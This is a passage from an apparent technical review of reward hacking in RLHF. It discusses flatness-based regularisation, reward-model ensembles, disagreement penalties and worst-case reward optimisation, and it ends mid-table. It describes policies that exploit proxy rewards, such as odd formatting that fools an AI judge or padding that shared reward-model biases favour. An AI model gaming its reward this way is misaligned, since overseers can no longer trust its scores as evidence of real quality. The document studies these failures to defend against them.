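Most work on flatness in neural networks perturbs the weights, but reward hacking comes from errors in the proxy reward's scores for particular outputs. Ackermann and colleagues connect flatness to these errors in three steps. First, a penalty on the gradient leads training towards flat maxima. Second, at a flat maximum, the proxy reward changes only gradually across the policy's outputs. Third, if the true reward also changes gradually, any steep change in the proxy must be an error, so a policy at a flat maximum avoids such errors.

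### Sharpness and SAM

Researchers usually define sharpness for a loss, which training minimises. A policy's loss is its average proxy reward with the sign reversed. For weights w, the worst-case sharpness within a radius ρ is

max over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ of loss(w + u) − loss(w)

where u is a perturbation to the weights and ‖u‖ its length. Close to a minimum, this is roughly ½λρ², where λ is the curvature in the most curved direction. In technical terms, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over random perturbations instead gives a quantity proportional to the Hessian's trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

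Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the worst case into a training method known as SAM. Apart from the usual penalty on large weights, it solves

min over w of [ max over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ of loss(w + u) ]

Finding the exact worst perturbation at every step would take too long, so SAM treats the loss as a straight slope within the neighbourhood. Each update has two steps:

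1. Calculate the gradient g at the current weights and move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Calculate the gradient there, return to w, and take an ordinary downhill step using this second gradient.

If g is (3, 4), its length is 5, so with ρ = 0.05, SAM calculates the second gradient at w + (0.03, 0.04). Each update needs two gradient calculations instead of one, so Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training twice as many passes through the data. SAM still did better on nearly every image task they tried. On the CIFAR-10 image data set, for example, it cut one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%.

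Their theoretical motivation is a bound on the loss on new data. With high probability, and under some technical conditions,

loss on new data ≤ worst training loss within ρ of w + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

where h is an increasing function. The bound assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data and that the loss measures the right thing. Applied to a policy, it concerns how well the proxy reward carries over from training prompts to new prompts. A policy that had learned to fool the reward model on the training prompts could satisfy the bound by fooling it equally well on new ones. Ackermann and colleagues therefore need a different argument to connect flatness with the true reward.

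### Penalising the gradient

Ideally, they would maximise the proxy reward minus the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current outputs. Calculating that loss would require fresh human comparisons throughout training, so they penalise the size of the gradient instead. In the form that their code implements, training maximises

J(φ) − (γ/2) · ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where ∇J(φ) is the gradient of the average proxy reward with respect to the policy's weights, and γ the strength of the penalty.

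The gradient of this penalty involves the Hessian, which is far too large to write down for a language model. A finite difference avoids the problem. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss at the current weights and g₂ the gradient after moving the weights by a small multiple h of g₁. The update then uses

g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/h

The fraction approximates the Hessian times g₁, which is half the gradient of ‖g₁‖². If γ equals h, the expression reduces to g₂, which is SAM's update with a perturbation of length h‖g₁‖ instead of a fixed length. Ackermann and colleagues set both γ and h to 0.001 in their mathematics experiments, so apart from clipping large gradients, those runs used a variant of SAM.

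The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, so the penalty is also zero there, however sharp the peak. The penalty affects training only away from the top. If a peak has curvature c, the gradient at a distance x from the top is cx. At a distance of 0.1, the squared gradient is 100 for a peak with curvature 100 and 0.01 for one with curvature 1. Training on small random batches rarely settles exactly at the top, so it incurs a much larger penalty near the sharp peak and tends to move towards flatter regions, though no theorem guarantees that a particular run will end at a flat maximum.

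### From flat weights to robust actions

The second step builds on Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, who studied policies that control simulated robots. Such a policy calculates an average action, for instance how hard to turn each joint, and adds some random noise. Lee and Yoon call a maximum E-flat if the total reward stays exactly the same for every weight perturbation up to length E. They call a policy action-robust with radius D if its reward stays the same when something shifts its actions by up to D. Their theorem states that an E-flat maximum gives an action-robust policy, with

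D ≤ ‖Jac‖ · E + terms of order E²

Jac is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the average action changes with each weight. A small change to the weights moves the average action by about the Jacobian times that change. If the change in weights doesn't lower the reward, then neither does the resulting shift in actions.

The inequality gives an upper bound on D, but a guarantee of robustness needs a lower bound. If an action hardly responds to any of the weights, perturbing the weights reveals little about how the reward depends on that action, and the reward could fall steeply as soon as the action changes. To a first approximation, E times the Jacobian's smallest singular value would give a lower bound, because that value measures how far a unit change in the weights can move the least responsive combination of actions.

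Lee and Yoon tested the idea by adding SAM to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained each version five times on three simulated robots, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the robots' actions.

| Robot | PPO, no noise | PPO, noise | SAM + PPO, no noise | SAM + PPO, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,758 | 1,469 | 6,523 | 4,949 |
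| Hopper | 3,217 | 1,467 | 3,766 | 2,312 |
| Walker2d | 4,883 | 607 | 5,129 | 2,033 |

The noise cut PPO's reward by 69%, 54% and 88% on the three robots, and that of the version with SAM by 24%, 39% and 60%. Training with SAM also led to much flatter maxima on two of the robots. On HalfCheetah, the largest curvature fell from about 15,200 to 276, while on Hopper it fell only from 131 to 81. Making Walker2d's torso 20% heavier reduced PPO's reward from 4,957 to 782 but didn't reduce the SAM version's. SAM also raised the reward when there was no noise, so part of its advantage may come from better training in general.

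One of their experiments comes closer to the problem of a faulty reward. They added random noise to the rewards during training, then measured performance without the noise. Training with noise lowered PPO's score on HalfCheetah by 1,132 points and the SAM version's by 540. But this noise averaged zero and didn't favour any behaviour, whereas a reward model's mistakes consistently favour some outputs.

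### Few steep pairs

Ackermann and colleagues relax Lee and Yoon's definition of a flat maximum and allow the reward to fall by up to a small amount d within the radius E. They then consider pairs of outputs that the policy might produce for the same prompt. A pair is steep if the two outputs are no more than δ apart but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Their Proposition 3.3 limits how often a policy at a flat maximum produces steep pairs. It assumes that the policy's outputs are its average output plus Gaussian noise Z, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most β per unit of distance. The slope at the average output is then at most

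G = d/D + βD/2 + β · (average length of Z)

If K/δ is greater than G, the probability of a steep pair satisfies

P(steep pair) ≤ 2 · P(‖Z‖ > r), where r = (K/δ − G)/β

The proof starts from the small drop d within distance D, which limits the slope of the proxy reward averaged over the noise. Bounding the slope without the average adds the last term of G. Because this slope can change only gradually, it stays below K/δ everywhere within r of the average output, so two outputs in that region can't form a steep pair. Any steep pair must have at least one output outside the region, and the factor of 2 covers the possibility that it is either one.

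Consider an example with a single action, β = 1, D = 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, where a pair counts as steep if K/δ = 0.7. If the reward falls by at most 0.05 within D, then G is 0.43, r is 0.27, and at most 1.4% of pairs are steep. If it falls by up to 0.10, r drops to 0.17 and the limit rises to 18%. The lack of a lower limit on D matters here too, because the formula for G divides d by D. If D were 0.05, a drop of 0.05 would allow a slope of more than 1, and the proposition would not limit the share of pairs this steep.

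### Steep pairs are errors

The third step assumes that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so two outputs no more than δ apart have true rewards that differ by at most Lδ. If their proxy rewards differ by more than K, and K is greater than Lδ, the proxy exaggerates or reverses the true difference.

Proposition 3.4 gives the cost of this in Bradley-Terry loss, measured on pairs from the current policy:

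loss(proxy) − loss(true reward) ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P(steep pair)

Suppose K = 3, Lδ = 1 and 10% of pairs are steep. Under the true reward, the preferred output of a close pair wins at most σ(1) = 73.1% of the time. For a steep pair, the proxy assigns one output a win probability above σ(3) = 95.3%. The two probabilities therefore differ by at least 0.2215. Twice the square of this gap is 0.098, and multiplying by the 10% of pairs that are steep gives an excess loss of at least 0.0098.

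This minimum is small compared with the loss of 0.69 for a reward model that gives every output the same score. It is also lower than the exact minimum for the same figures, 0.027, because the proof uses a simple inequality in place of the exact excess loss.

### Flat but wrong

Proposition 3.4 shows that steep pairs imply a loss, but not that a proxy without steep pairs has little loss. A proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by −1 is a counterexample. It changes exactly as gradually as the true reward, so with K = 3 and Lδ = 1 it has no steep pairs. But it ranks every pair in the wrong order, and where the true rewards differ by 1, its excess loss is 0.46 per pair, almost 50 times the minimum in the example above. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out flat but incorrect maxima, and that if a proxy has them, gradient regularisation could even cause reward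 hacking. They saw no such case in their experiments.

Another limitation is that the accuracy measure, the Bradley-Terry loss, compares two outputs of the same policy for the same prompt. If a policy gives the same fraudulent answer every time, the proxy and the true reward both give each output a 50% chance of winning. The excess loss is therefore zero, even if the proxy reward is high and the true reward is terrible. More generally, a proxy can accurately compare a policy's outputs with each other and still misjudge whether they are any good. To detect this failure, the comparison would have to include outputs from elsewhere, such as the original policy.

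Ackermann and colleagues describe one sharp exploit, a wrong answer with strange formatting that confuses an AI judge. The same answer would score badly without the formatting. A commenter on the LessWrong post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts that exploits are generally sharper than honest solutions. The commenter argues that the reward function has no special category for hacks, so there is no obvious reason for them to be more sensitive to changes in the weights, and suggests comparing the reward around known hacks with the reward around other solutions.

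### The assumptions and language models

The assumptions fit robot control fairly well, because turning a joint slightly further usually changes the result only slightly. They fit language models much less well.

A language model chooses one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. No answer lies halfway between "Paris" and "Lyon", so the model has no average output to which it could add Gaussian noise. A small change to a robot policy's weights shifts its actions slightly, so flatness in the weights tests the reward of new actions. In a language model, a small change mostly alters how often it produces outputs that it could already produce. Outputs that are similar to its usual ones but that it almost never produces have little effect on the average reward, so flatness in the weights reveals little about them.

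A language model's large output space also weakens the bound. Suppose each output is a point with 4,096 coordinates, a plausible size for a language model's internal representation, and the noise in each coordinate still has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average length of Z then rises from 0.08 to about 6.4. With the other figures unchanged, the limit on steep pairs falls below 100% only when K/δ is above about 13, compared with about 0.5 for a single action.

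The argument also requires a way to measure the distance between answers. Counting changed words would treat "the drug is safe" as close to "the drug is not safe", although their true rewards may be far apart. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes as it processes text, in the hope that they reflect meaning. Two answers with the same meaning but different formatting would then be close together, and a large difference in their proxy rewards would be a sign of error.

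But even with a good measure of meaning, the true reward may not be smooth. If the correct answer to a calculation is 42, an answer of 41 may be worth nothing, and one wrong character can stop a program from running. L must then be large, and once Lδ reaches K, Proposition 3.4 no longer applies. A steep change in the proxy may be correct. Ackermann and colleagues concede that in reasoning tasks, the true reward could be above zero for only one answer in one format.

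Image generators fit the theory more closely because their outputs are continuous. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces an image's reward with an estimate of the lowest reward among slightly altered versions of the image. The paper reports that perturbing both the images and the weights reduced reward hacking more than perturbing either alone.

### The same function, flat or sharp

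In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the more general objection that different weights can compute exactly the same function but differ in sharpness.

The simplest example is a model that multiplies two weights, with the loss

(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give a product of 1 and a loss of zero. The Hessian's trace at a minimum is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the loss by 0.01 at (1, 1) and by 1 at (10, 0.1).

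Networks with rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, have the same freedom. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues prove that for such a network with one hidden layer, this rescaling can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp by the Hessian measure. Another definition of flatness is the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low. They prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum that doesn't set a whole layer to zero, so it can't be used to compare those minima.

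The gradient penalty has the same weakness. In the two-weight example, the weights (1.049, 1.049) and (10, 0.11) both give a product of about 1.1. The squared gradient is about 0.09 for the first pair and 4.0 for the second, so the penalty would favour the first pair even though both behave identically.

Lee and Yoon's theorem is less vulnerable to the rescaling objection because it multiplies the flat radius by the size of the Jacobian. If the loss may rise by 0.01, the flat radius is about 0.07 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1). The Jacobian's size is 1.41 at the first point and 10 at the second, so the product is 0.1 at both. Flatness in the weights is informative about behaviour only when combined with how strongly the weights affect the outputs, which neither SAM nor the gradient penalty takes into account. The problem is probably smaller when a developer compares policies trained from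 the same starting model with the same recipe, since training is unlikely to rescale their layers very differently. This isn't guaranteed, though, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still treats the objection as a critical limitation of the flat-minima hypothesis.

### Scale-invariant sharpness

One remedy is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size. Kwon and colleagues introduced the resulting measure, adaptive sharpness, in 2021. For small random perturbations, it is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, each multiplied by the square of the corresponding weight. In the two-weight example, it equals 4 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) show in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that no multiplicative rescaling that leaves the network's outputs unchanged affects adaptive sharpness.

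Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested whether sharpness predicts which models do well on new data. One test closely resembles choosing from a near-optimal set. Other researchers had trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but on one type of deliberately tricky sentence their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Andriushchenko's team measured the sharpness of 50 of these models. Its rank correlation with the error on the tricky sentences never exceeded 0.04, so choosing the flattest model would have been barely better than choosing at random.

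In some of their other tests, flatter models did worse. Among 72 image classifiers, nearly all fine-tuned from one pretrained model with different settings, flatter models consistently made more errors on unusual images such as sketches. The learning rate probably explains this. Higher learning rates produced flatter models but also moved them further from the pretrained model, whose features worked better on unusual images. A similar problem could arise in RLHF, where policies also start from a pretrained model and may lose abilities as they move away from it.

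Andriushchenko and colleagues found a strong positive correlation among small convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, but it did not hold across different settings. They also analysed a simple model in which average-case sharpness was the better measure when only a few inputs mattered, and worst-case sharpness was better when many inputs mattered about equally.

These results are compatible with Foret and colleagues' finding that SAM improves test accuracy. A training method can help even if the quantity it targets is a poor way to rank finished models, because the method changes the whole course of training. The evidence from Andriushchenko and colleagues is more relevant to a developer choosing among existing policies, and it is discouraging. But they studied classifiers and measured errors on new data, not how much true reward a policy lost by exploiting a proxy.

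*Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to language models trained on automatically checked answers and reports that SAM reduces distribution sharpening, in which training concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs. It claims to be the first to use SAM after a language model's initial training, although Ackermann and colleagues had already used nearly the same update in their mathematics runs.

### A flat maximum and a flat landscape

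A policy's gradient can also be small because the landscape around it is flat, with no maximum nearby. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that this happens when a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. They measure this similarity by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt.

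They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

The result holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps.

Accuracy doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a policy nearly always writes one of three answers, which a reward model correctly ranks with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The reward model gives scores near −1 and 1 only to answers the policy almost never writes. Even if it ranks every pair correctly, the policy gets almost no signal about which way to change. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly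 accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to raise the true reward than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The inaccurate model's accuracy can be as low as 2 divided by the number of possible answers, which is the accuracy of a model that ranks one answer correctly against all the others and reverses every other pair.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can produce a steep landscape for one policy and a flat one for another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores for the policy's answers were more spread out.

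This complicates the use of the gradient as a warning sign. A small gradient may mean that the policy has reached a broad, sound maximum, but it may also mean that the reward model gives all the policy's answers similar scores. A policy that always gives the same answer has no reward variance, so its reward gradient is close to zero whether that answer is excellent or fraudulent. At the other extreme, *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that associates flat minima with policies trained to act more randomly. A developer who compares policies by their gradients would therefore also need to check how varied their outputs are and judge the quality of those outputs by something other than the proxy reward.

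## Repeated training: reward models that score alike and judge differently

Developers can test how far the preference data determine a reward model's scores by training the model several times with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, while the data, network and settings stay the same. If the models are equally accurate on text similar to the training data but score a policy's outputs differently, the data did not determine the scores of those outputs.

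### The Rashomon set

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Other researchers later called all the models with nearly the best accuracy the "Rashomon set". For reward models, this is the near-optimal set of the fitting landscape, except that researchers usually define it by accuracy on test data instead of training loss.

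*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies the practical consequences of underspecification, where a training procedure reliably produces models that have the same test accuracy but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The team trained several copies of each system, usually changing only the random starting weights, and checked that the copies had almost the same test accuracy (D'Amour, 2021, *Revisiting Rashomon*). They then ran stress tests, which measured properties that test accuracy doesn't cover. In medical imaging systems, for example, how much the type of camera affected the results depended substantially on the random seed. Across all the systems, stress test results varied much more than test accuracy did, sometimes by a factor of ten. The BERT models that differed so widely on tricky sentences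 show the same pattern.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough study of this kind on reward models. A reward model is usually a pretrained language model fine-tuned on preferences, so researchers can vary the random seed at either stage. The team pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using a different seed and a different sample of text from the same source for each run. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for every size and task.

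The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, the reward models scored summaries of Reddit posts, and in the second, they scored the helpfulness of a chat assistant's replies. In the third, they scored summaries of news articles for consistency with the article, and learned from labelled examples instead of preference pairs.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on helpfulness and 91.3% on factual consistency. The standard deviation across the 25 models was at most 1.2 percentage points for every size and task, so accuracy alone gave a developer little reason to prefer one over another.

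The models disagreed more when choosing among many answers. In the best-of-n test, one reward model picked the summary it scored highest out of n, and the researchers compared that score with the scores other reward models gave the same summary. The table gives the average scores for the largest models on Reddit summaries.

| Who scores the chosen summary | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
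| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.16 | 2.88 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 1.81 | 2.35 |

When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the reward rose by 2.21 on its own scores. The gain was 1.96 when scored by models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one pretrained model and its fine-tuning. This is the optimiser's curse again, but here scoring the summaries with other models reveals it.

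The remaining 1.68 may still include errors. If all 25 models overrate long summaries, they will all score a long summary as an improvement. Scoring one model's choices with another can therefore show that part of a gain is spurious without showing that the rest is real.

The models also chose different summaries. Given 64 candidates, two of the largest models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 26% of the time if they didn't. Random choices would agree 1.6% of the time. Larger models were more accurate but didn't agree more often; the figures for the smallest models were 59% and 30%.

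Reinforcement learning moved policies towards text on which equally accurate reward models disagreed more. Eisenstein's team trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps. The correlation between pairs of reward models' rankings of these summaries fell as training went on. It fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining. When two reward models rank a pair of summaries in opposite orders, at least one must be wrong, but their accuracy on familiar data doesn't show which.

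### Ten scores for one answer

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured how much reward models differ in the scores they give the same answer. They ran ten reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark for comparing reward models, and calculated the variance of the ten scores for each preferred answer. In all four parts of the benchmark, the median variance was above 3 and the mean above 4, so the standard deviation was typically about 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 2 between two answers corresponds to an 88% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one.

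Such a spread would be harmless if the models differed only by a constant added to every score. Banerjee and his co-authors therefore also calculated the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, where any such constant cancels out. This variance was substantial too.

This rules out constant offsets but not differences in scale. If one model's scores were twice another's, their gaps would differ, but both models would still rank every pair the same way. The share of pairs that the models rank in opposite orders would be more direct evidence of disagreement.

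The ten models were also closely related. The researchers trained one reward model from Gemma, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, then attached nine more reward heads. Each head is a single layer of 2,048 weights that turns the network's internal features into a score. They froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten heads, for half a pass through the data. Training a head this way is a convex problem, so the heads could not settle in separate local optima. The spread probably reflects short training from different starting weights and features that the data barely constrain. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are better evidence about full retraining because each of their reward models had its own network.

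### Three ways to combine scores

If several reward models disagree, developers can train a policy on a combination of their scores. The models together form an ensemble. For k reward models with scores R₁ to Rₖ, the usual rules are

- mean: (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k
- minimum: the lowest of R₁ to Rₖ
- mean minus variance: mean − λ · variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement

In the invented example below, three reward models score three answers to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5.

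| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | **3.00** | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.70 | **1.6** | 1.70 |
| C | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.20 | 1.4 | **2.04** |

Each rule chooses a different answer. The mean picks A because model 1 scores it so highly. The minimum picks B, which no model scores very highly but none scores below 1.6. The variance penalty picks C because two models give it good scores and the third scores it only slightly lower. The mean has chosen badly if model 1 overrates A, but if model 1 is the only one to score A accurately, the other two rules have rejected an excellent answer.

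The minimum also depends on the arbitrary constant in each model's scores. If training had made every score from model 3 lower by 2, A would still have the highest mean. But the lowest scores would be −1.0 for A, −0.2 for B and 0.6 for C, so selecting by the minimum would give C instead of B. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

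The variance penalty also depends on scale. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the same λ gives the penalty twice as much weight relative to the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtract the standard deviation, which doubles along with the mean.

### The first ensemble experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which they describe as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in RLHF for language models. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, much smaller proxies (most with 44 million parameters) and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's preference labels reversed. The five members of each ensemble started from the same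 pretrained model and were fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds.

Best-of-n selection used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75% (70% according to the paper's abstract). The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case. The mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy, since one reward model's large error can still raise the average.

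Under reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising the variance of its scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which kept the policy's gold score considerably lower. Ensembles still helped with larger reward models or more data.

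*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found a similar benefit with fewer computing resources by using a single reward model with three heads in place of three complete models. Across three runs of each method, the gold reward rose and then fell under ordinary training, and the three-headed model reduced this overoptimisation. Other researchers average the ensemble members' weights instead of their scores, so that only one model has to run.

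The noise in Coste and colleagues' experiment was unusually favourable to ensembles. They reversed labels regardless of the responses' content, so the noise didn't consistently favour any type of answer, and a reward model's mistakes in fitting it would depend partly on its seed. Human annotators also have consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which every member of an ensemble can learn.

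### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from human annotators for two of their tasks. They compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five that shared one run. When the largest reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, a single model's pick beat the untrained policy's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90.0% with different pretraining. The mean was usually the best or close to the best of the rules they tried for combining scores. The minimum was generally worse, although it did slightly better than the mean with small reward models on Reddit summaries.

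The researchers used a larger reward model, with 11 billion parameters in its public version, to judge which summary was better. This model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and might have made the same errors, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those preferences. Its judgments also favored the ensembles, but they showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the policy worse.

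The limits of ensembles are clearest with the smallest reward models. The next table gives the larger reward model's scores for policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained to be helpful. Each column is a set of training runs with a different weight on the KL penalty, and the ensembles average their members' scores.

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
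|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Ensemble, same pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, the score falls as soon as the penalty becomes weaker. With the ensemble that uses different pretraining, the policy can move further before the score falls, and the score drops much less at the weakest penalty. It still drops from 1.75 to 1.22, so the ensemble delays overoptimisation but does not prevent it. With the largest reward models, ensembles with different pretraining showed no such decline on either human-preference task over the range of penalties tested.

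This makes the choice of seeds important. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared their pretraining, which saves compute but leaves them with many of the same errors. Pretraining five models instead of one takes far more compute, and few developers could do it for a large language model. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others could study such ensembles.

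### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble helps only when its members fail on different outputs. Suppose each of five reward models wrongly gives a high score to 20% of possible exploits. If their failures are independent, all five fail together on 0.03% of exploits, and the minimum score catches the rest. Now suppose a bias in the data makes all five fail on the same 15% of exploits, and each also fails independently on enough of the others to bring its total to 20%. Each model is as accurate as before, but the minimum score now misses 15% of exploits, and a policy that trains for long enough is likely to find them.

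Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors of this kind in policies trained with their more diverse ensembles. They found several:

- The helpful assistant wrote lists in about half of its answers, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and annotators had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them. Three of the five reward models produced the same habit when used alone.
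- The summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. The annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, but far shorter ones than these.
- The news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict the article.

The shared habit in the news summaries probably explains why ensembles helped little on that task, since the same simple strategy could earn high scores from all the reward models.

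Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement among ensemble members is a good sign of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data. Far from those data, the members may all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction, so that they agree most strongly on the answers for which they have the least evidence.

Agreement among the members is therefore evidence of correctness only to the extent that their errors are independent. Retraining can't establish that independence, because it reuses the same preferences. D'Amour similarly objects to averaging over a Rashomon set. He compares it to averaging contradictory causal explanations that fit the data equally well, which rarely gives the right one. In the 2020 study, when the models' stress-test results varied widely, an average of the models sometimes did worse than the best individual model, though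 finding that model required the stress test.

### Penalising moves towards disputed answers

Banerjee and colleagues use disagreement in another way. Instead of subtracting the variance from the reward, they multiply the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of its scores, σ²:

reward − σ² · ln(policy probability / reference probability)

Doubling an answer's probability then carries a penalty of 0.69σ². The penalty is 0.69 at a variance of 1 and 2.77 at a variance of 4, so it takes a much larger reward to move the policy towards answers on which the heads disagree.

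A closely related method is provably less likely than ordinary training to produce a policy worse than the reference if each answer's estimated reward is its true reward plus independent normal noise with a mean of zero. In a simulation with three possible answers, the method reduced this chance from 39% to 0.15%.

To test the method on language models, they trained 80 policies without the variance-weighted penalty and 80 with it. The policies started from GPT-2, a small, old language model, and learned from the average score of the ten heads. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward. The average true reward was similar under both methods, at 0.31 and 0.34. But 29% of the ordinary policies did worse than the reference, compared with 5% of the penalized policies, and the variance of true reward between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012 with the penalty.

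The large number of training runs makes this an unusually good measurement of how much policies vary when their training differs only by chance, but it is weaker evidence for the variance weighting. In the published algorithm, ordinary training gives the log-probability ratio a weight of 1, while the new method gives it a weight of σ², which averaged more than 4 on the benchmark answers. The new penalty may therefore have been several times stronger overall, and a strong penalty keeps policies close together however it is weighted. A comparison with a uniform penalty of the same average strength would separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of a stronger penalty.

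The researchers also trained larger models on rewards from Gemini and DeepSeek models, which they prompted to give a range of plausible scores for the beauty of a text. They trained on a random score from each range and treated the midpoint as the true reward. The risk of ending up below the reference fell in every case, from 36% to 7% in one but only from 48% to 41% in another. But the errors in this experiment average zero by construction, so it doesn't test errors that consistently favour some answers. A shared error could even become easier to exploit. If every head overrates lists by the same amount, the variance for lists is low, and the policy incurs little penalty for moving towards them.

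### Training against the worst plausible reward

An ensemble contains only the few reward models that someone happened to train. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that resembles the proxy to a given degree. Following *Correlated Proxies*, they measure resemblance by the correlation r between two rewards on the behaviour of a reference policy. Their set contains all reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy on that behaviour, with a fixed mean and standard deviation. These functions can differ greatly on behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. Training then looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable function in the set:

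max over policies of [ min over R in the set of average R ]

This max-min problem looks intractable because the set is infinite, but the inner minimum has an exact formula. If the proxy and all the rewards in the set have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, each reward in the set equals

r · proxy + √(1 − r²) · (a part uncorrelated with the proxy)

The policy's departure from the reference splits in the same way, into a part that the proxy explains and a remainder. The least favourable reward is the one whose uncorrelated part penalises exactly that remainder. The policy's worst-case average is then

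r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

where P is its average proxy reward and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of its distance from the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives four types of answer equally often. The proxy scores two of them 1 and the other two −1, and r is 0.7. Policy X gives the two high-scoring types equally often, while policy Y always gives the first of those two.

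| Answer type | Proxy reward | Policy X | Policy Y | Least favourable reward for Y |
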